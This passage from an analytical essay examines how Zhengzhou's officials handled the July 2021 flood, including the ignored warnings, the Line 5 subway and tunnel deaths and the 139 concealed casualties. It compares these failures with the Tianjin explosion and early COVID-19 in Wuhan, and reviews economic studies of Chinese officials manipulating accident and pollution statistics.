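Henan's leaders had also ordered special flood preparations on 13 and 16 July, and a State Council working group had reached Zhengzhou two days before the storm, according to *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident* (2022), a study by safety researchers in China and the Netherlands. The city responded with routine measures. The investigators wrote that 17 and 18 July should have been the critical period for preparation and that the city did not use it. The rules required a level I response when the Changzhuang reservoir got into serious difficulty, but the city did not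 start one in time.

The province raised its response to level II at 18:00 on 20 July and to level I at 03:00 the next morning, both times after the city. A provincial level has to reflect conditions across all of Henan, so the later times do not prove neglect. But an inquiry that did not include the provincial government might have examined them more closely.

### Why the warnings did not close the city

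Under the provincial rules that Tao and Han describe, a weather bureau in Henan issues the forecast and informs the local government, but cannot close schools itself. The government and its departments take whatever steps are needed, such as suspending work and classes or controlling traffic. The red warnings advised people to cancel gatherings and send students and workers home, but the city government did not order these measures, and most people went to work as usual on the morning of 20 July. According to Dialogue Earth, the city recommended staggered commuting times only after most people had arrived at work.

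No rule in Zhengzhou effectively tied the colour of a warning to the level of the response, so the decision was up to the party secretary, Xu Liyi, and the mayor, Hou Hong. The investigators found that the city's top leaders assumed rain in northern China would not be very heavy, and that the main risks lay in the Yellow River and the reservoirs. The leaders had received the warnings and misjudged them but, as far as the evidence goes, did not try to hide them. Their judgement had some basis in experience, since Zhengzhou averages 641 mm of rain a year and Henan's last comparable disaster was in 1975.

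*A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident* traces the delay to a system that puts the head of the local government in charge of emergencies. Orders move quickly in this system, but Zhengzhou's chief executive was new to the job and had little expertise in disasters, and nobody in the city's emergency structure had the power to correct a bad decision. The researchers propose a standing committee of experts that could bypass a mayor and appeal to a higher government. This probably would not have helped much in Zhengzhou, where higher governments had already told the city to prepare but apparently did not check whether it had. The study also recommends that higher governments supervise such preparations more closely.

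Responsibility below the top leaders was badly divided. Zhengzhou had separate command bodies for floods, urban flooding, weather disasters and geological disasters, and the one for floods had four offices. Turning rainfall forecasts into practical warnings was also split between departments. The urban management bureau was supposed to warn the public about flooded streets but did not, and the water bureau issued its warnings about rivers and reservoirs very late. Residents therefore received rainfall figures in millimetres without learning which roads or villages were in danger. City and county weather bureaus in Henan issued 1,184 warnings, but residents later told reporters that they had ignored them or had not understood the numbers.

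By the afternoon, the leaders no longer had an overall picture. They hurried from one trouble spot to another, and some ended up at the same place while others got stuck on the road. No city leader was at the command centre. The investigators treated this as a failure of leadership, but officials had reason to want to be seen at disaster sites. On 21 July, Xi Jinping's instructions on the floods still told officials to direct the work from the front line. The investigators later recommended that a city's top leaders stay at headquarters, or leave a named deputy in charge when they visit a site.

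### Who could have stopped Line 5

Fourteen people died on subway Line 5. *Causal Analysis and Prevention Measures for Extreme Heavy Rainstorms in Zhengzhou* (Xu, Han and Xu, 2022) reports that 953 passengers got out. City rules from 2013 allowed the operator, the city-owned Zhengzhou Metro Group, to suspend a line without waiting for the mayor when severe weather made safe operation impossible. The city government could also have ordered the closure as a traffic control measure, and the transport bureau, which supervised the operator's safety work, could have pressed for it.

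Water was leaking into Line 5 in several places by 16:00, about the time of the fifth red warning. The operator's emergency plan required a senior manager to take charge in the control centre, but none was there, and the company did not start its emergency response. Floodwater then broke through a retaining wall at the Wulongkou rail yard and poured into the tunnel. *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident* dates the breach to about 17:00, while Tao and Han date it to about 18:00.

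The last good chance to save the passengers was at Haitansi station, where the train had stopped. At 17:46, an hour and three quarters after the first leaks, a dispatcher told the driver to continue. The driver stopped again when water covered the rails, and the dispatcher ordered the train to reverse. It went back about 30 metres and lost power at a lower point in the tunnel. The driver was following the dispatcher's order, although Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds* describes the reversal as the driver's error. The dispatcher may not have known where the water was, since the control centre seems to have lacked adequate monitoring.

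Inside the company, the branch that ran the trains also did not promptly tell head office about the danger. The operator announced the closure of the whole network at 18:42, when the passengers were already trapped. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Subway Disaster That Killed 14 in Central China* (2021) describes a man who reached the next station just after 19:30, looking for his wife. Staff insisted that nobody was left in the tunnel, and he had to video-call her to convince them. Survivors estimated that the first rescuers reached the train at about 21:00.

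The wall that gave way belonged to a yard built 30 metres from its approved site, on lower ground. The design firm had changed the plans without approval, the builders worked from drawings that nobody had reviewed, and part of the wall could hold back almost no water. The metro company accepted the work anyway. *A flood of questions*, a Chinese news report by Zhao from the week after the flood, also describes a drainage ditch near the yard that workers had covered with concrete slabs months before. As with the planning papers for Ruihai's yard in Tianjin, several organisations had a chance to notice that the construction did not match what officials had approved.

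### The Jingguang tunnel and the villages

Closing the Jingguang North Road tunnel, which runs for 1.8 kilometres near the main railway station, would have been far simpler than closing a subway. Its management unit could have shut the entrances while the police turned traffic away. According to Sixth Tone, cars began to back up at the southern exit at about 16:00, and water was already rushing in when the tunnel closed at 16:16. Tao and Han say the water came in about 15 minutes later. By 17:30 most of the tunnel was under water. Six people drowned, including two schoolchildren who had ridden in on an electric bicycle, and the flood submerged 247 vehicles.

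Engineers knew the danger well. About ten years earlier, specialists had identified the surrounding district as one of the most flood-prone in Zhengzhou and pointed out that water the drains could not carry away would run towards the lowest point. The tunnel's pumps could together handle only about one cubic metre a second. Tao and Han suggest gates or road signs that close such places automatically once water reaches a set depth, so nobody would have to make the decision during a storm.

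The subway and the tunnel attracted most of the public attention but account for only 20 of the 380 dead and missing. In Wangzongdian, a village in the hills, 23 people died or disappeared when floodwater built up behind a road embankment across a gully and burst through. Local officials had a poor emergency plan and moved people out too late. Officials did better at the Guojiazui reservoir, where road builders had blocked the spillway and water ran over the dam. They evacuated 98,000 people. Local governments could evidently move large numbers of people quickly when they accepted that the danger was real.

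### What the limits of forecasting excuse

The weather bureau's defenders argued that no forecast could have given the storm's exact strength and location. Zhengzhou's weather bureau told Xinmin Weekly (2021) that forecasters can usually name an area where severe local rain may fall, but not the precise spot. The magazine added that even in the United States, day-ahead forecasts of heavy rain are only 22–23% accurate, and that northern China's rare storms are harder to predict than those in the south. Deutsche Welle's *豪雨之後鄭州出現嚴重內澇* (2021) also reported that the forecasts had been wrong about the storm's timing, strength and location. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Zhengzhou's rainfall and could not reproduce the storm, but this adds little to the argument because their model extrapolates from past rainfall and does not simulate the atmosphere.

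This is a fair defence of the forecasters, and it excuses some of what the city did. Nobody could have known on 18 July that 201.9 mm of rain would fall on Zhengzhou in one hour two days later, a record for mainland China, or which villages would flood. Much of the damage was also unavoidable by then. Only one of the main urban area's 38 drainage zones met the city's planned standard, and the rain on 20 July was 1.6 to 2.5 times what that standard allowed for. The city had spent over 19 billion yuan on a programme to absorb rainwater, but more than half went on landscaping and greenery.

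The uncertainty is a much weaker excuse for keeping the city open on 20 July. Officials need a precise forecast to choose which villages to evacuate, but not to tell a whole city to stay at home. They also had measurements by 11:00, when the city raised its response and its notice recorded fast-rising rivers and several reservoirs above their flood limits. Most of the deaths in the hills came two to four hours later.

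Other cities in Henan had a similar amount of rain and far fewer deaths. Hebi, north of Zhengzhou, received an average of 589 mm during the week of the storm, compared with 534 mm in Zhengzhou, and lost one person. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Zhengzhou, because Hebi is much smaller and did not have such an extreme hour of rain. The heaviest rain also did not return to the north until 21 July, after people across the province had seen how destructive it could be. Still, total rainfall cannot explain such a large difference in deaths.

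The best evidence that Zhengzhou could have shut down in July 2021 is that it did so when heavy rain returned a month later. The city closed workplaces, schools and public transport, although forecasting had not improved. It followed a method from Shenzhen, a southern city used to typhoons, in which forecasters give increasingly exact warnings from three days to one hour ahead and each warning leads to agreed measures. By August 2025, a red warning in Zhengzhou required a citywide shutdown, according to Ma and Zhang (2025), in *China’s Zhengzhou Issues Red Rainstorm Warning, Hikes Emergency Flood Response Status*. The city had raised its flood response only to level III at the time, so a shutdown no longer depended on the flood response level. A later trial guide from the transport ministry, *城市轨道交通运营防汛防台风指南*, tells subway operators to decide in advance which stations and lines they will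 close at each warning level, and to give front-line staff more power to act.

If most day-ahead forecasts of heavy rain are wrong, a city that automatically shuts down for each one will often do so unnecessarily, and a mayor who cares about economic growth has a reason to wait. But a red warning covers only the next three hours, and Zhengzhou had received three of these warnings by mid-morning.

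### How the toll rose from 12 to 398

The city announced the first public death toll of 12 on the morning of 21 July, China Daily reported. Later figures covered the whole province.

| Date | Announced toll | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July, morning | 12 dead | Urban Zhengzhou |
| 21 July, later | 25 dead, 7 missing | Henan |
| 27 July | 63 dead | Henan |
| About 30 July | 99 dead | Henan |
| 2 August | 302 dead, 50 missing | Henan, including 292 dead and 47 missing in Zhengzhou |
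| 21 January 2022 | 398 dead or missing as of 30 September | Henan, including 380 in Zhengzhou |

The figure for 27 July comes from DG ECHO's *China* (2021), a bulletin from the European Commission's humanitarian office. The final figure comes from the State Council's investigators, as reported in Caixin's *Zhengzhou Officials ‘Deliberately Obstructed’ Reporting of Deaths, Disappearances in Flooding, Report Finds* (2022). Bloomberg's *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood* reports that the toll's jump from 99 to 302 within three days made residents suspicious. The State Council announced its inquiry on 2 August, the same day as the new toll. Global Times' *State Council Sets Up Investigation Team to Carry Out Truthful Review* (2021) quotes experts who thought a credible investigation was needed to rebuild trust in local governments.

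Some of the delay had innocent causes. The storm cut power to about 750,000 customers in Zhengzhou, and Tao and Han found that the province needed eight days to work out how many towns and people the floods had affected. Many victims died alone or in small groups in the hills, where it takes time to find bodies. But the largest increase in the reported death toll came ten days or more after the flood. According to Sixth Tone, more than a week after the disaster Zhengzhou had reported only 97 deaths to higher authorities, about a quarter of its final total.

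Outsiders could not easily tell that anything was wrong. Tao and Han published their paper on 2 January 2022, less than three weeks before the State Council's findings. They relied largely on official press conferences, treated the 2 August death toll as precise, and judged that the government had released information promptly during the rescue.

### The 139 concealed cases

The national emergency ministry's *自然灾害情况统计调查制度* (2020), which governs disaster statistics, forbids false, incomplete or late figures. The investigators found that Zhengzhou broke these rules. It did not compile and report casualties every day as required, and officials deliberately obstructed and concealed reports of people who had died or gone missing. At various stages, they concealed the deaths or disappearances of 139 people.

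English accounts tend to merge these findings. Bloomberg wrote that officials "either concealed or delayed" 139 cases, so readers can't tell how many were only reported late. The Chinese text applies the legal term for concealment (瞒报) to all 139 and treats the missing daily reports as a separate problem. The English summary from China's State Council also describes the cases as deliberately withheld, but puts the number at "up to 139".

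| Level of government | People concealed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| City of Zhengzhou | 75 | 54% |
| Counties and county-level cities | 49 | 35% |
| Townships and urban subdistricts | 15 | 11% |

The investigators' figures, as given in Zhengzhou Daily, add up to 139 cases. More than half stopped at the city government, the last level before the province. Village and township officials, who are closest to the deaths, accounted for only one in nine. If the city's 75 cases are correctly attributed, lower officials or other sources had probably told it about many of these people, and it failed to pass the information on.

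According to Sixth Tone, the city government did not actively look for casualties and set up barriers in the reporting process that kept the reported number of missing people down. Such barriers are harder to detect than an invented figure because each case appears to be awaiting confirmation. The underreporting continued until provincial and central authorities had pressed the city several times. These authorities therefore knew or suspected that the count was too low before the State Council's team began work. The team took complaints and tips from the public, so relatives could report people left off the list.

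The published totals suggest that most of the hidden cases came out within about two weeks of the flood, under pressure from above, and not through the inquiry five months later. Zhengzhou's total of dead and missing rose by 41 between 2 August and the final count, from 339 to 380. Unless officials removed many names from the list in the meantime, at least 98 of the 139 concealed people must already have been in the August figure. Concealment cannot explain the whole jump in the toll. The province added 203 deaths in those three days, and at least 64 of them must have been late reports or newly found bodies.

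The investigators did not publish a motive. A low toll would have made the city's slow response look less serious, and officials could hope to avoid a national inquiry because the State Council had never before investigated a natural disaster of this kind. In Tianjin, the toll passed the threshold for a State Council investigation on the first day, and everyone could see the crater. Zhengzhou's dead were mostly scattered across a large area. The deaths on Line 5, which survivors had described to reporters, would have been almost impossible to hide, but the death of a farmer swept away in a mountain valley might have been known only to a family and a village committee.

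In Dengfeng, a county-level city under Zhengzhou, floodwater entered an aluminium plant and met molten metal, causing an explosion that killed five people. The township's party committee and government did not truthfully report how the five had died, and compensated their families with money meant for rebuilding after the flood. Five deaths in an industrial accident would normally require a report to the province and an investigation by the city. Passing them off as ordinary flood deaths would have spared both the firm and the township that investigation.

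Caixin's opinion article *The Zhengzhou Disaster Cover-Up Spotlights a Longstanding Reflex* (2022) welcomed the investigators' openness but called underreporting a systemic practice among local authorities. The investigators also said that the city's other weaknesses, such as neglected drains and muddled warnings, existed to varying degrees in many parts of the country.

### Reporters and bereaved families

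Families of the Line 5 victims had trouble getting basic answers. One passenger, Zou, slipped from the tunnel wall and vanished into the water while trying to reach the station. A passenger who had been with him begged rescuers that night to look for him. His wife, Bai, travelled from Shanghai to ask the metro company to continue the search, and the company agreed only on the night of 22 July, more than 48 hours after the flood. Searchers found his body on 25 July. By 11 August the company had still not told her why it had waited.

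Metro staff refused more than ten requests from Sixth Tone for interviews and information. The company said it was investigating its own response and would publish the results. The reporters met a resident near the rail yard who was going over the route himself to work out what had caused the accident. He would not give his name, and said the authorities must make changes "even if they don't tell the public the truth in the end".

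The investigators listed six failings in Zhengzhou, none of them about the treatment of reporters or families. They criticised the media for not doing enough to spread the weather warnings.

### Who was punished, and for what

The party's central disciplinary commission gave Xu Liyi a severe warning and demoted him. Henan's authorities did the same to the mayor, Hou Hong. They removed one vice-mayor, Wu Fumin, from his posts and gave two others serious demerits. Altogether they took action against 89 officials. Three of them were in detention when the report came out: the head of the city's emergency management bureau, a deputy general manager of the metro company and an official who had supervised the quality of subway construction. Less than a week later, the city had a new acting mayor (Hou, 2022, *Floods spark reshuffle in Zhengzhou*).

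Police also arrested eight company employees, including people who had designed or built the Line 5 rail yard, on suspicion of crimes connected with unsafe construction and serious accidents. After the Tianjin explosion, courts had sent 25 officials to prison. The contrast partly reflects law and evidence, since bribes and illegal permits are easier to prosecute than a failure to believe a weather forecast.

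It is much harder to tell how, or whether, anyone was punished for concealing the deaths. In its announcement about Xu, the disciplinary commission cited poor awareness of risk, weak preparation and a mishandled response, and held him responsible in general terms for the city's other problems. Henan cited dereliction of duty in its announcement. Neither announcement mentioned the 139 people, so an official in another city could not learn from them whether anyone had been punished more severely for hiding a death than for reacting too slowly to the rain.

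## What the three disasters share and where they differ

Zhengzhou's officials hid deaths after the flood, when most of the victims could no longer be saved. At Tianjin and in Wuhan, people withheld information early enough that sharing it could have saved lives. The table compares the three disasters at each of the five points where information can fail. "Hidden" means deliberately withheld, and "ignored" means known but not acted on.

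| Point of failure | Tianjin, 2015 | COVID-19, 2019–20 | Zhengzhou, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | Unrecognised: Ruihai's staff did not know what the customs section held | Unrecognised until about 26 December, then sound among doctors | Sound: forecasters issued red warnings |
| Telling the regulator | Hidden: Ruihai registered no major hazard, and its assessors left out key defects | Sound: hospitals phoned local disease control offices | Sound: the weather bureau informed the city government |
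| Telling higher government | Ignored before the fire: regulators apparently did not pass on what they knew. Sound after the explosion | Late, then hidden: officials bypassed the national system, then denied that hospital staff were infected | Sound for the forecast. Hidden for 139 deaths and disappearances |
| Acting on the warning | Ignored: regulators left the yard open | Ignored in Wuhan, where public events went ahead. Late in Beijing | Ignored: the city stayed open on 20 July |
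| Telling the public | Late: officials took days to name the chemicals and account for the port's firefighters | Hidden: Wuhan announced no new cases for 13 days, and Beijing held back the genome and its own assessment | Sound for the forecast. Late for the death toll |

Some of these marks are judgements. For example, the investigators mostly found neglect by Tianjin's regulators, but if the regulators kept quiet about Ruihai to protect themselves, the third cell in that column should read "hidden".

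The three disasters are most alike in the fourth row. Each time, local officials who could have closed the yard, cancelled the banquet or stopped the trains already had enough information to justify doing so. Better reporting to Beijing alone would therefore not have been enough.

People hid information in all three disasters, but who hid it and from whom varied. In Tianjin, Ruihai and its assessors misled regulators. In the early COVID-19 outbreak, Wuhan's officials misled the central government, and the central government misled the public and other countries. In Zhengzhou, city officials misled the provincial government.

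### Four explanations for the failures

Fear of punishment fits Zhengzhou's hidden deaths best, because the officials who withheld victims' names worked for governments that had just mishandled the storm. But it cannot explain why the city stayed open on the morning of 20 July, because officials afraid of being blamed for deaths had good reason to close the schools.

For Wuhan, the evidence of fear is mixed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers it very plausible that local officials played down the outbreak, because China's centralised government discourages them from sending bad news to Beijing. Swaine agrees that the system discourages bad news but found no evidence that it did so in Wuhan. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because Swaine relied almost entirely on openly published Chinese material, in which officials would hardly admit to such a motive. Lv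 and colleagues describe a more specific fear, that street protests, particularly during important political events, can end a local leader's career. Wuhan's leaders may have been more afraid of public alarm during the January meetings than of a virus that might fade away.

The explanation that officials lacked authority to disclose information applies mainly to Wuhan. Global Voices' *Public outcry over Wuhan coronavirus leads to blame game in China* reports that the local government told critics that central control of information prevented it from sharing news in real time. According to Swaine, Zhong Nanshan similarly complained that China CDC was only a technical department that had to report level by level and could not address the public.

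Lv and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that Wuhan had too much authority. Under the Emergency Response Law and the national plan for health emergencies, the State Council takes charge only at Level I, the highest of four levels. Below that, the local government directs disease surveillance, sets the emergency level and decides when to warn the public, while the National Health Commission can only advise. China's laws conflicted in 2020, so both sides could cite real rules, but neither argument excuses what officials told visiting experts. The division of authority also doesn't explain the failures in Tianjin, where the law required the transport bureau to publish Ruihai's permissions, or in Zhengzhou, where the rules required daily casualty reports.

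Inability to recognise the danger explains almost all of the failure in Wuhan until about 26 December, and part of the failure on the night of the Tianjin fire. It is also the best explanation for Zhengzhou's inaction before the flood. An English summary from China's State Council describes the city's authorities as seriously lacking awareness of the risks of extreme weather. Sixth Tone also reported that Zhengzhou was still working towards being able to absorb 199 mm of rain a day by 2030, which suggests that planners thought much heavier rain was too unlikely to prepare for. However, Zhengzhou's leaders had forecasts to rely on, unlike the first doctors in Wuhan.

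Ignorance cannot explain why information was hidden, because people cannot deliberately withhold a fact they do not know. It therefore does not excuse Ruihai's owners, who knew they lacked permission to operate.

In Wuhan, however, it became hard to tell ignorance from concealment. Swaine notes that hospitals had to convene experts within 12 hours of finding a case of unexplained pneumonia, and report it immediately if they still had no diagnosis. Local authorities instead required experts at the hospital, district, city and province to examine each case before anyone could report it as confirmed. Wang Guangfa, one of the national experts, said that the epidemic had been judged by groups rather than individuals. When so many people have to agree, a government can remain officially uncertain even though its doctors are sure.

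Private gain explains the information failure in Tianjin but little of what went wrong in the other two disasters. In 2015 Ruihai handled about 60,000 tonnes of goods a month, more than 14 times the approved amount, according to China's State Council. Accurate records would have shown that most of this business broke the rules. The state-owned Tianjin Port Group also had a conflict of interest. City and district agencies had unlawfully given it some of their regulatory powers, so it supervised safety in a port from which it earned its income. The investigators found that ammonium nitrate had been stored illegally at the port for a long time.

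There is no comparable evidence that anyone paid officials to hide the outbreak in Wuhan or the deaths in Zhengzhou. The factory explosion in Dengfeng is a partial exception, because the township's false account of five deaths spared a firm an investigation. If private gain includes promotion, it applies to Wuhan too, but that broader motive is hard to distinguish from fear of punishment.

None of the four explanations accounts well for the many officials at Tianjin who took no bribes, knew something was wrong and did nothing. Divided responsibility, which lets each agency assume that another will act, probably explains more of their inaction. The city controlled the port but not its police and firefighters, and the rules left unclear who was responsible for safety in the customs section where the fire began. Zhengzhou's separate command bodies created a similar problem.

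### Local interests and the centre's demand for stability

Many scholars attribute these failures to the different interests of higher and lower levels of government. Beijing needs to know about a danger that could spread, while a city's leaders want to protect their records and the local economy. Almendron's *Wuhan officials tried to cover up covid-19* says the result is "feigned compliance, distortion and subterfuge" when these interests diverge.

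Lv and colleagues trace the problem to two reforms after SARS. The central government created the direct reporting system, and it also gave local governments more power over the response so that they could act faster. The second reform undermined the first because it strengthened the local leaders whose orders hospitals and health offices already prioritized.

Other writers put more of the blame on Beijing. Paltemaa argues that China's leaders see disasters as a major threat to the regime, because mishandling one can damage the party's legitimacy. *Those Who Have Disappeared (Again)* (Paltemaa, 2024) describes how disaster management became part of national security policy under Xi Jinping, with the party taking direct charge. After a disaster, local authorities now typically send police to seal off the area, admit only approved media and put victims' families in hotels, away from journalists.

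The main example He gives is the May 2024 collapse of an expressway in Guangdong province, which killed at least 48 people. An article based on interviews with people connected to the disaster vanished from the internet within two hours. A Caixin article questioning the quality of construction also disappeared quickly. Almost three months later, the authorities had not published the victims' names. This is good evidence that officials restrict what is released to the public, but it does not show whether Guangdong's officials reported honestly to Beijing.

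If local interests are the whole problem, the public should learn the truth soon after Beijing does. If the centre's demand for stability is to blame, the truth should stay hidden even after Beijing knows it. Zhengzhou fits the first prediction, because higher authorities pressed the city for the true death toll and the State Council published it. The six days after 14 January 2020 fit the second, because officials reassured the public while preparing for a pandemic.

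Tianjin falls between the two. Central investigators exposed Ruihai and the regulators, while the authorities restricted what journalists could publish. It seems that the central government usually wants accurate reports for itself but does not always want the public to have them. Its concern for stability does not always lead to secrecy, either. During the 2013 H7N9 bird flu outbreak, China shared so much information that the head of the WHO publicly thanked it.

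The centre's preferences also help create the local interests. Because appraisals weigh stability so heavily, a mayor who keeps an outbreak quiet during political meetings denies Beijing information it needs but acts in line with its priorities. Lv and colleagues suggest giving health authorities binding power over disease reporting and connecting hospitals' own systems to the national network, so that the network detects outbreaks automatically. They warn that the problem could return in another form as long as appraisals reward growth and stability. Their proposal also assumes that the party's concerns would not influence China CDC.

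### What official investigations leave out

Central investigators mostly blamed local government for both the Tianjin and Zhengzhou disasters. In the Tianjin case, China's State Council listed 171 people for prosecution, discipline or criticism. Only six worked for central agencies, four for the transport ministry and two for the customs administration.

None of the six came from the public security ministry or the national work-safety regulator. Yang Huanning, who led the inquiry, was a vice-minister of public security when it began and head of the work-safety regulator by the time the report came out. The investigators asked the regulator only to learn lessons and improve, although party investigators were separately looking into its previous head.

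This pattern does not prove bias. Local officials approved Ruihai's yard, so an independent inquiry would also have found most of the fault in Tianjin. The investigators also criticised one of their own members, recommending a serious demerit for a vice-minister of transport and a formal self-criticism from the ministry to the State Council.

The investigators also admitted national weaknesses, including the lack of a single law on hazardous chemicals. But they treated these as gaps in the rules and did not ask which central officials had left them open. Beijing likewise saw its lapses over COVID-19 as "techno-bureaucratic gaps", according to *COVID-19 and the International Politics of Blame*. The investigators' findings against their own side are therefore more reliable evidence than their silence about central decisions, such as the restrictions on the press.

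The State Council published no comparable report on Wuhan, so much of the evidence comes from people who were trying to avoid blame. *When Transparency Meets Accountability* (Ran and Yan, 2021) describes a public quarrel in early 2020 between the central government's health experts and officials in Hubei and Wuhan over who had delayed the news. Social media users called it a "scapegoating contest". Chinese officials usually blame their subordinates, but this time local officials blamed their superiors.

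Ran and Yan argue that public demands for transparency increased the pressure from above to assign responsibility, which gave both sides a stronger motive to protect themselves. The central leadership ended the quarrel by holding local officials accountable. Swaine points out that it had also fired the health minister over SARS in 2003. It is unclear whether shifting blame in this way works, and Cai's review of the research, *The politics of blame avoidance in China*, found few studies of the question.

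China CDC had an incentive to say that Wuhan failed to report, and Wuhan's mayor to say that the law restricted what he could do, so both accounts need checking against documents from the time.

The missing report also skews the comparison between the disasters. Leaked memos and recordings show much of what Beijing knew in January 2020, but no similar evidence has emerged of what central officials knew about the chemicals in Tianjin's port or the state of Zhengzhou's drains. Beijing may look worse on COVID-19 partly because outsiders could see more of what it did.

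In August 2025 the State Council's General Office issued provisional measures for investigating natural disasters. The measures may make future inquiries more consistent, but they will not make them more independent if the central government still chooses the investigators.

### Does harsh punishment deter hiding or encourage it?

After Tianjin, China's State Council investigators concluded that penalties for breaking the rules on hazardous chemicals were too light to deter anyone, which was partly true. A firm that built a dangerous-goods site in a port without approval risked an initial fine of at most 50,000 yuan, a thousandth of Ruihai's original registered capital. But regulators could also confiscate a firm's income from unlicensed trading and fine it two to five times that amount. They did not do this to Ruihai. The small chance of being penalized gave the company more reason to break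 the rules than the size of the penalties did.

Beijing took a harsher line on COVID-19. On 24 January 2020, according to Swaine, the State Council invited the public to send in information and warned that it would treat concealment seriously. By early February the authorities had begun removing hundreds of officials. Zhengzhou's officials still hid deaths about a year and a half later. This is weak evidence that deterrence fails, because nobody knows how many other officials reported honestly after seeing what had happened in Hubei.

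The effect of harsh punishment depends on what it punishes. Suppose an official who reports a disaster honestly suffers a penalty D for having let it happen. An official whom superiors catch hiding it suffers D plus an extra penalty H. If the chance of being caught is *p*, honesty costs D and hiding costs, on average, *p* × (D + H). Hiding is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*p* < D ÷ (D + H).

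If the penalty for the disaster (D) is 4 and the penalty for hiding (H) is 6, hiding benefits an official when the chance of discovery is below 40%. Doubling D raises that threshold to about 57%, so more officials have a reason to hide. Doubling H instead lowers it to 25%, so fewer do.

Once an official has hidden something, confessing brings the full penalty of 10 for certain, while staying silent brings it only if someone finds out. Doubling the penalty for hiding raises the full penalty to 16, which can deter officials from hiding a disaster but also discourage those already hiding one from admitting it. A lower penalty for correcting a false report early would encourage confessions, but it would also make the first false report less risky.

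Officials could see from Tianjin and Zhengzhou that letting a disaster happen could lead to prison, but that hiding deaths carried no clear extra penalty. This makes hiding them more attractive.

This calculation is too simple for Zhengzhou, where officials at three levels of government withheld names and each had to consider what the others might reveal. It also applies less well to warning signs, because the disaster may never happen. In early January 2020, a public alarm in Wuhan would certainly have disrupted the political meetings, while silence would have hurt officials only if the virus spread. Even a severe penalty has little effect on someone who thinks the disaster is unlikely.

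Some public administration scholars therefore propose that superiors tolerate honest mistakes made under uncertainty, so that officials can act early without fearing punishment if they are wrong. But superiors would have to judge an official's good faith in hindsight, often while the public demanded that someone take the blame.

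## How often bad news is hidden: studies and later emergencies

The disasters in Tianjin, Wuhan and Zhengzhou became famous because of information failures. A county that reports a factory fire within the hour, or evacuates a village because of a forecast, rarely attracts a national inquiry or a book. The three disasters can therefore show how reporting fails in China, but not how often it fails.

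Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable. Barbara Geddes gave the classic warning in a 1990 article, *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies whose governments repressed labour unions and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes found little sign of this when she looked at developing countries in general.

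The famous cases may also understate how often officials hide bad news, because successful concealment never enters the record. To estimate how common hiding is, researchers need evidence that does not depend on someone getting caught. Economists have looked for it in large sets of official figures and in readings from instruments that officials could not adjust.

### Accident deaths that stop short of the ceiling

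In 2004 the central government began giving each province "death ceilings", limits on deaths from various kinds of accident. Officials had a worse chance of promotion if their province exceeded a ceiling. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

Their method relies on nobody being able to control the number of accidental deaths exactly. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 1,000 and its safety record makes 1,000 deaths the most likely total. If the deaths are independent, chance alone will move the total by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) in a typical year. Accidents that kill several people at once make the total even less predictable. Provinces that report honestly should therefore finish slightly above their ceilings about as often as slightly below them.

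Fisman and Wang found instead that reported deaths dropped off sharply at the ceiling in every category of accident, which they call suggestive of manipulation. Extra safety effort could explain part of the drop, since a province close to its limit in November could save lives by shutting dangerous mines until the new year. But some provinces would act too late or have bad luck in December, so effort alone should produce a gradual decline around the ceiling rather than a sudden drop.

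The break does not show how many deaths officials hid. A province with 1,003 deaths and a ceiling of 1,000 needs to omit only three, or 0.3% of the total, to comply. A province far below its ceiling has nothing to gain by cheating, and one far above it may be unable to hide enough deaths. The study is therefore strong evidence that officials will alter a figure when a small change protects their careers, but it tells us little about the accuracy of accident statistics as a whole.

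Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety. Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce one another. But some of the extra fall may have come from city officials undercounting deaths, since they now had their own reason to do so.

### What happened when machines measured the air

Air pollution is a better test because an instrument can replace the official who used to supply the figure. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied China's switch to automated monitoring. They compared readings just before and just after the switch in 654 tests. Connecting a new monitor would not make actual pollution jump that day, and because cities switched on different days, bad weather could not have coincided with every switch.

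Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the old figures had been about 26% too low (1 − 1 ÷ 1.35). Some of the gap may have come from differences between instruments rather than lying. But the gap is an average across the tests, so it is hard to blame on a handful of dishonest cities.

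The false figures also affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which predict purchases well, rose after automation. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that people had spent too little on protection because they did not know how bad the air was.

Officials continued to manipulate the readings after monitoring was automated. City environmental bureaus still maintained the machines, and some officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings fell too low to be believable. In 2016 the environment ministry therefore transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms. The ministry paid the firms itself and assigned each firm cities in several provinces, so that none would grow too close to local officials.

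Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that many cities got around this as well. The six firms also sold monitoring equipment and services to local governments, so a city could not pay its monitor for running the national stations but could give it other business. To see whether cities did so, the researchers compared two changes:

(contracts with the city's own monitor, after 2016 minus before) − (contracts with the other five firms, after 2016 minus before)

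In 2015, the chance of a contract in any given quarter was 12.5% among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city's own monitor than for other firms. Once a city had signed such a contract, the pollution recorded at its stations fell, but satellite estimates did not change.

Fisman and colleagues found the increase in contracts only where city leaders were still young enough for promotion, which suggests that the motive was to win promotion. Senior officials must retire at 60 and need at least three years left to take a new post, so a leader aged 58 or more when promotions are decided is too old to be promoted.

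Local regulators then acted on the false readings, or used them as an excuse for leniency. Penalties for air pollution became rarer for factories within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station, but penalties for water and noise pollution did not. The researchers roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's gains in cities that gave such contracts.

The satellite estimates are much less precise than readings from ground stations, and a city may have had good reasons to buy more equipment from a firm it already knew, but neither explains why the effect depended on the age of the city's leaders. The bigger limitation is that only 39% of the cities that did business with any of the six firms gave a contract to the firm that monitored them, so many cities apparently did not try to win their monitor over.

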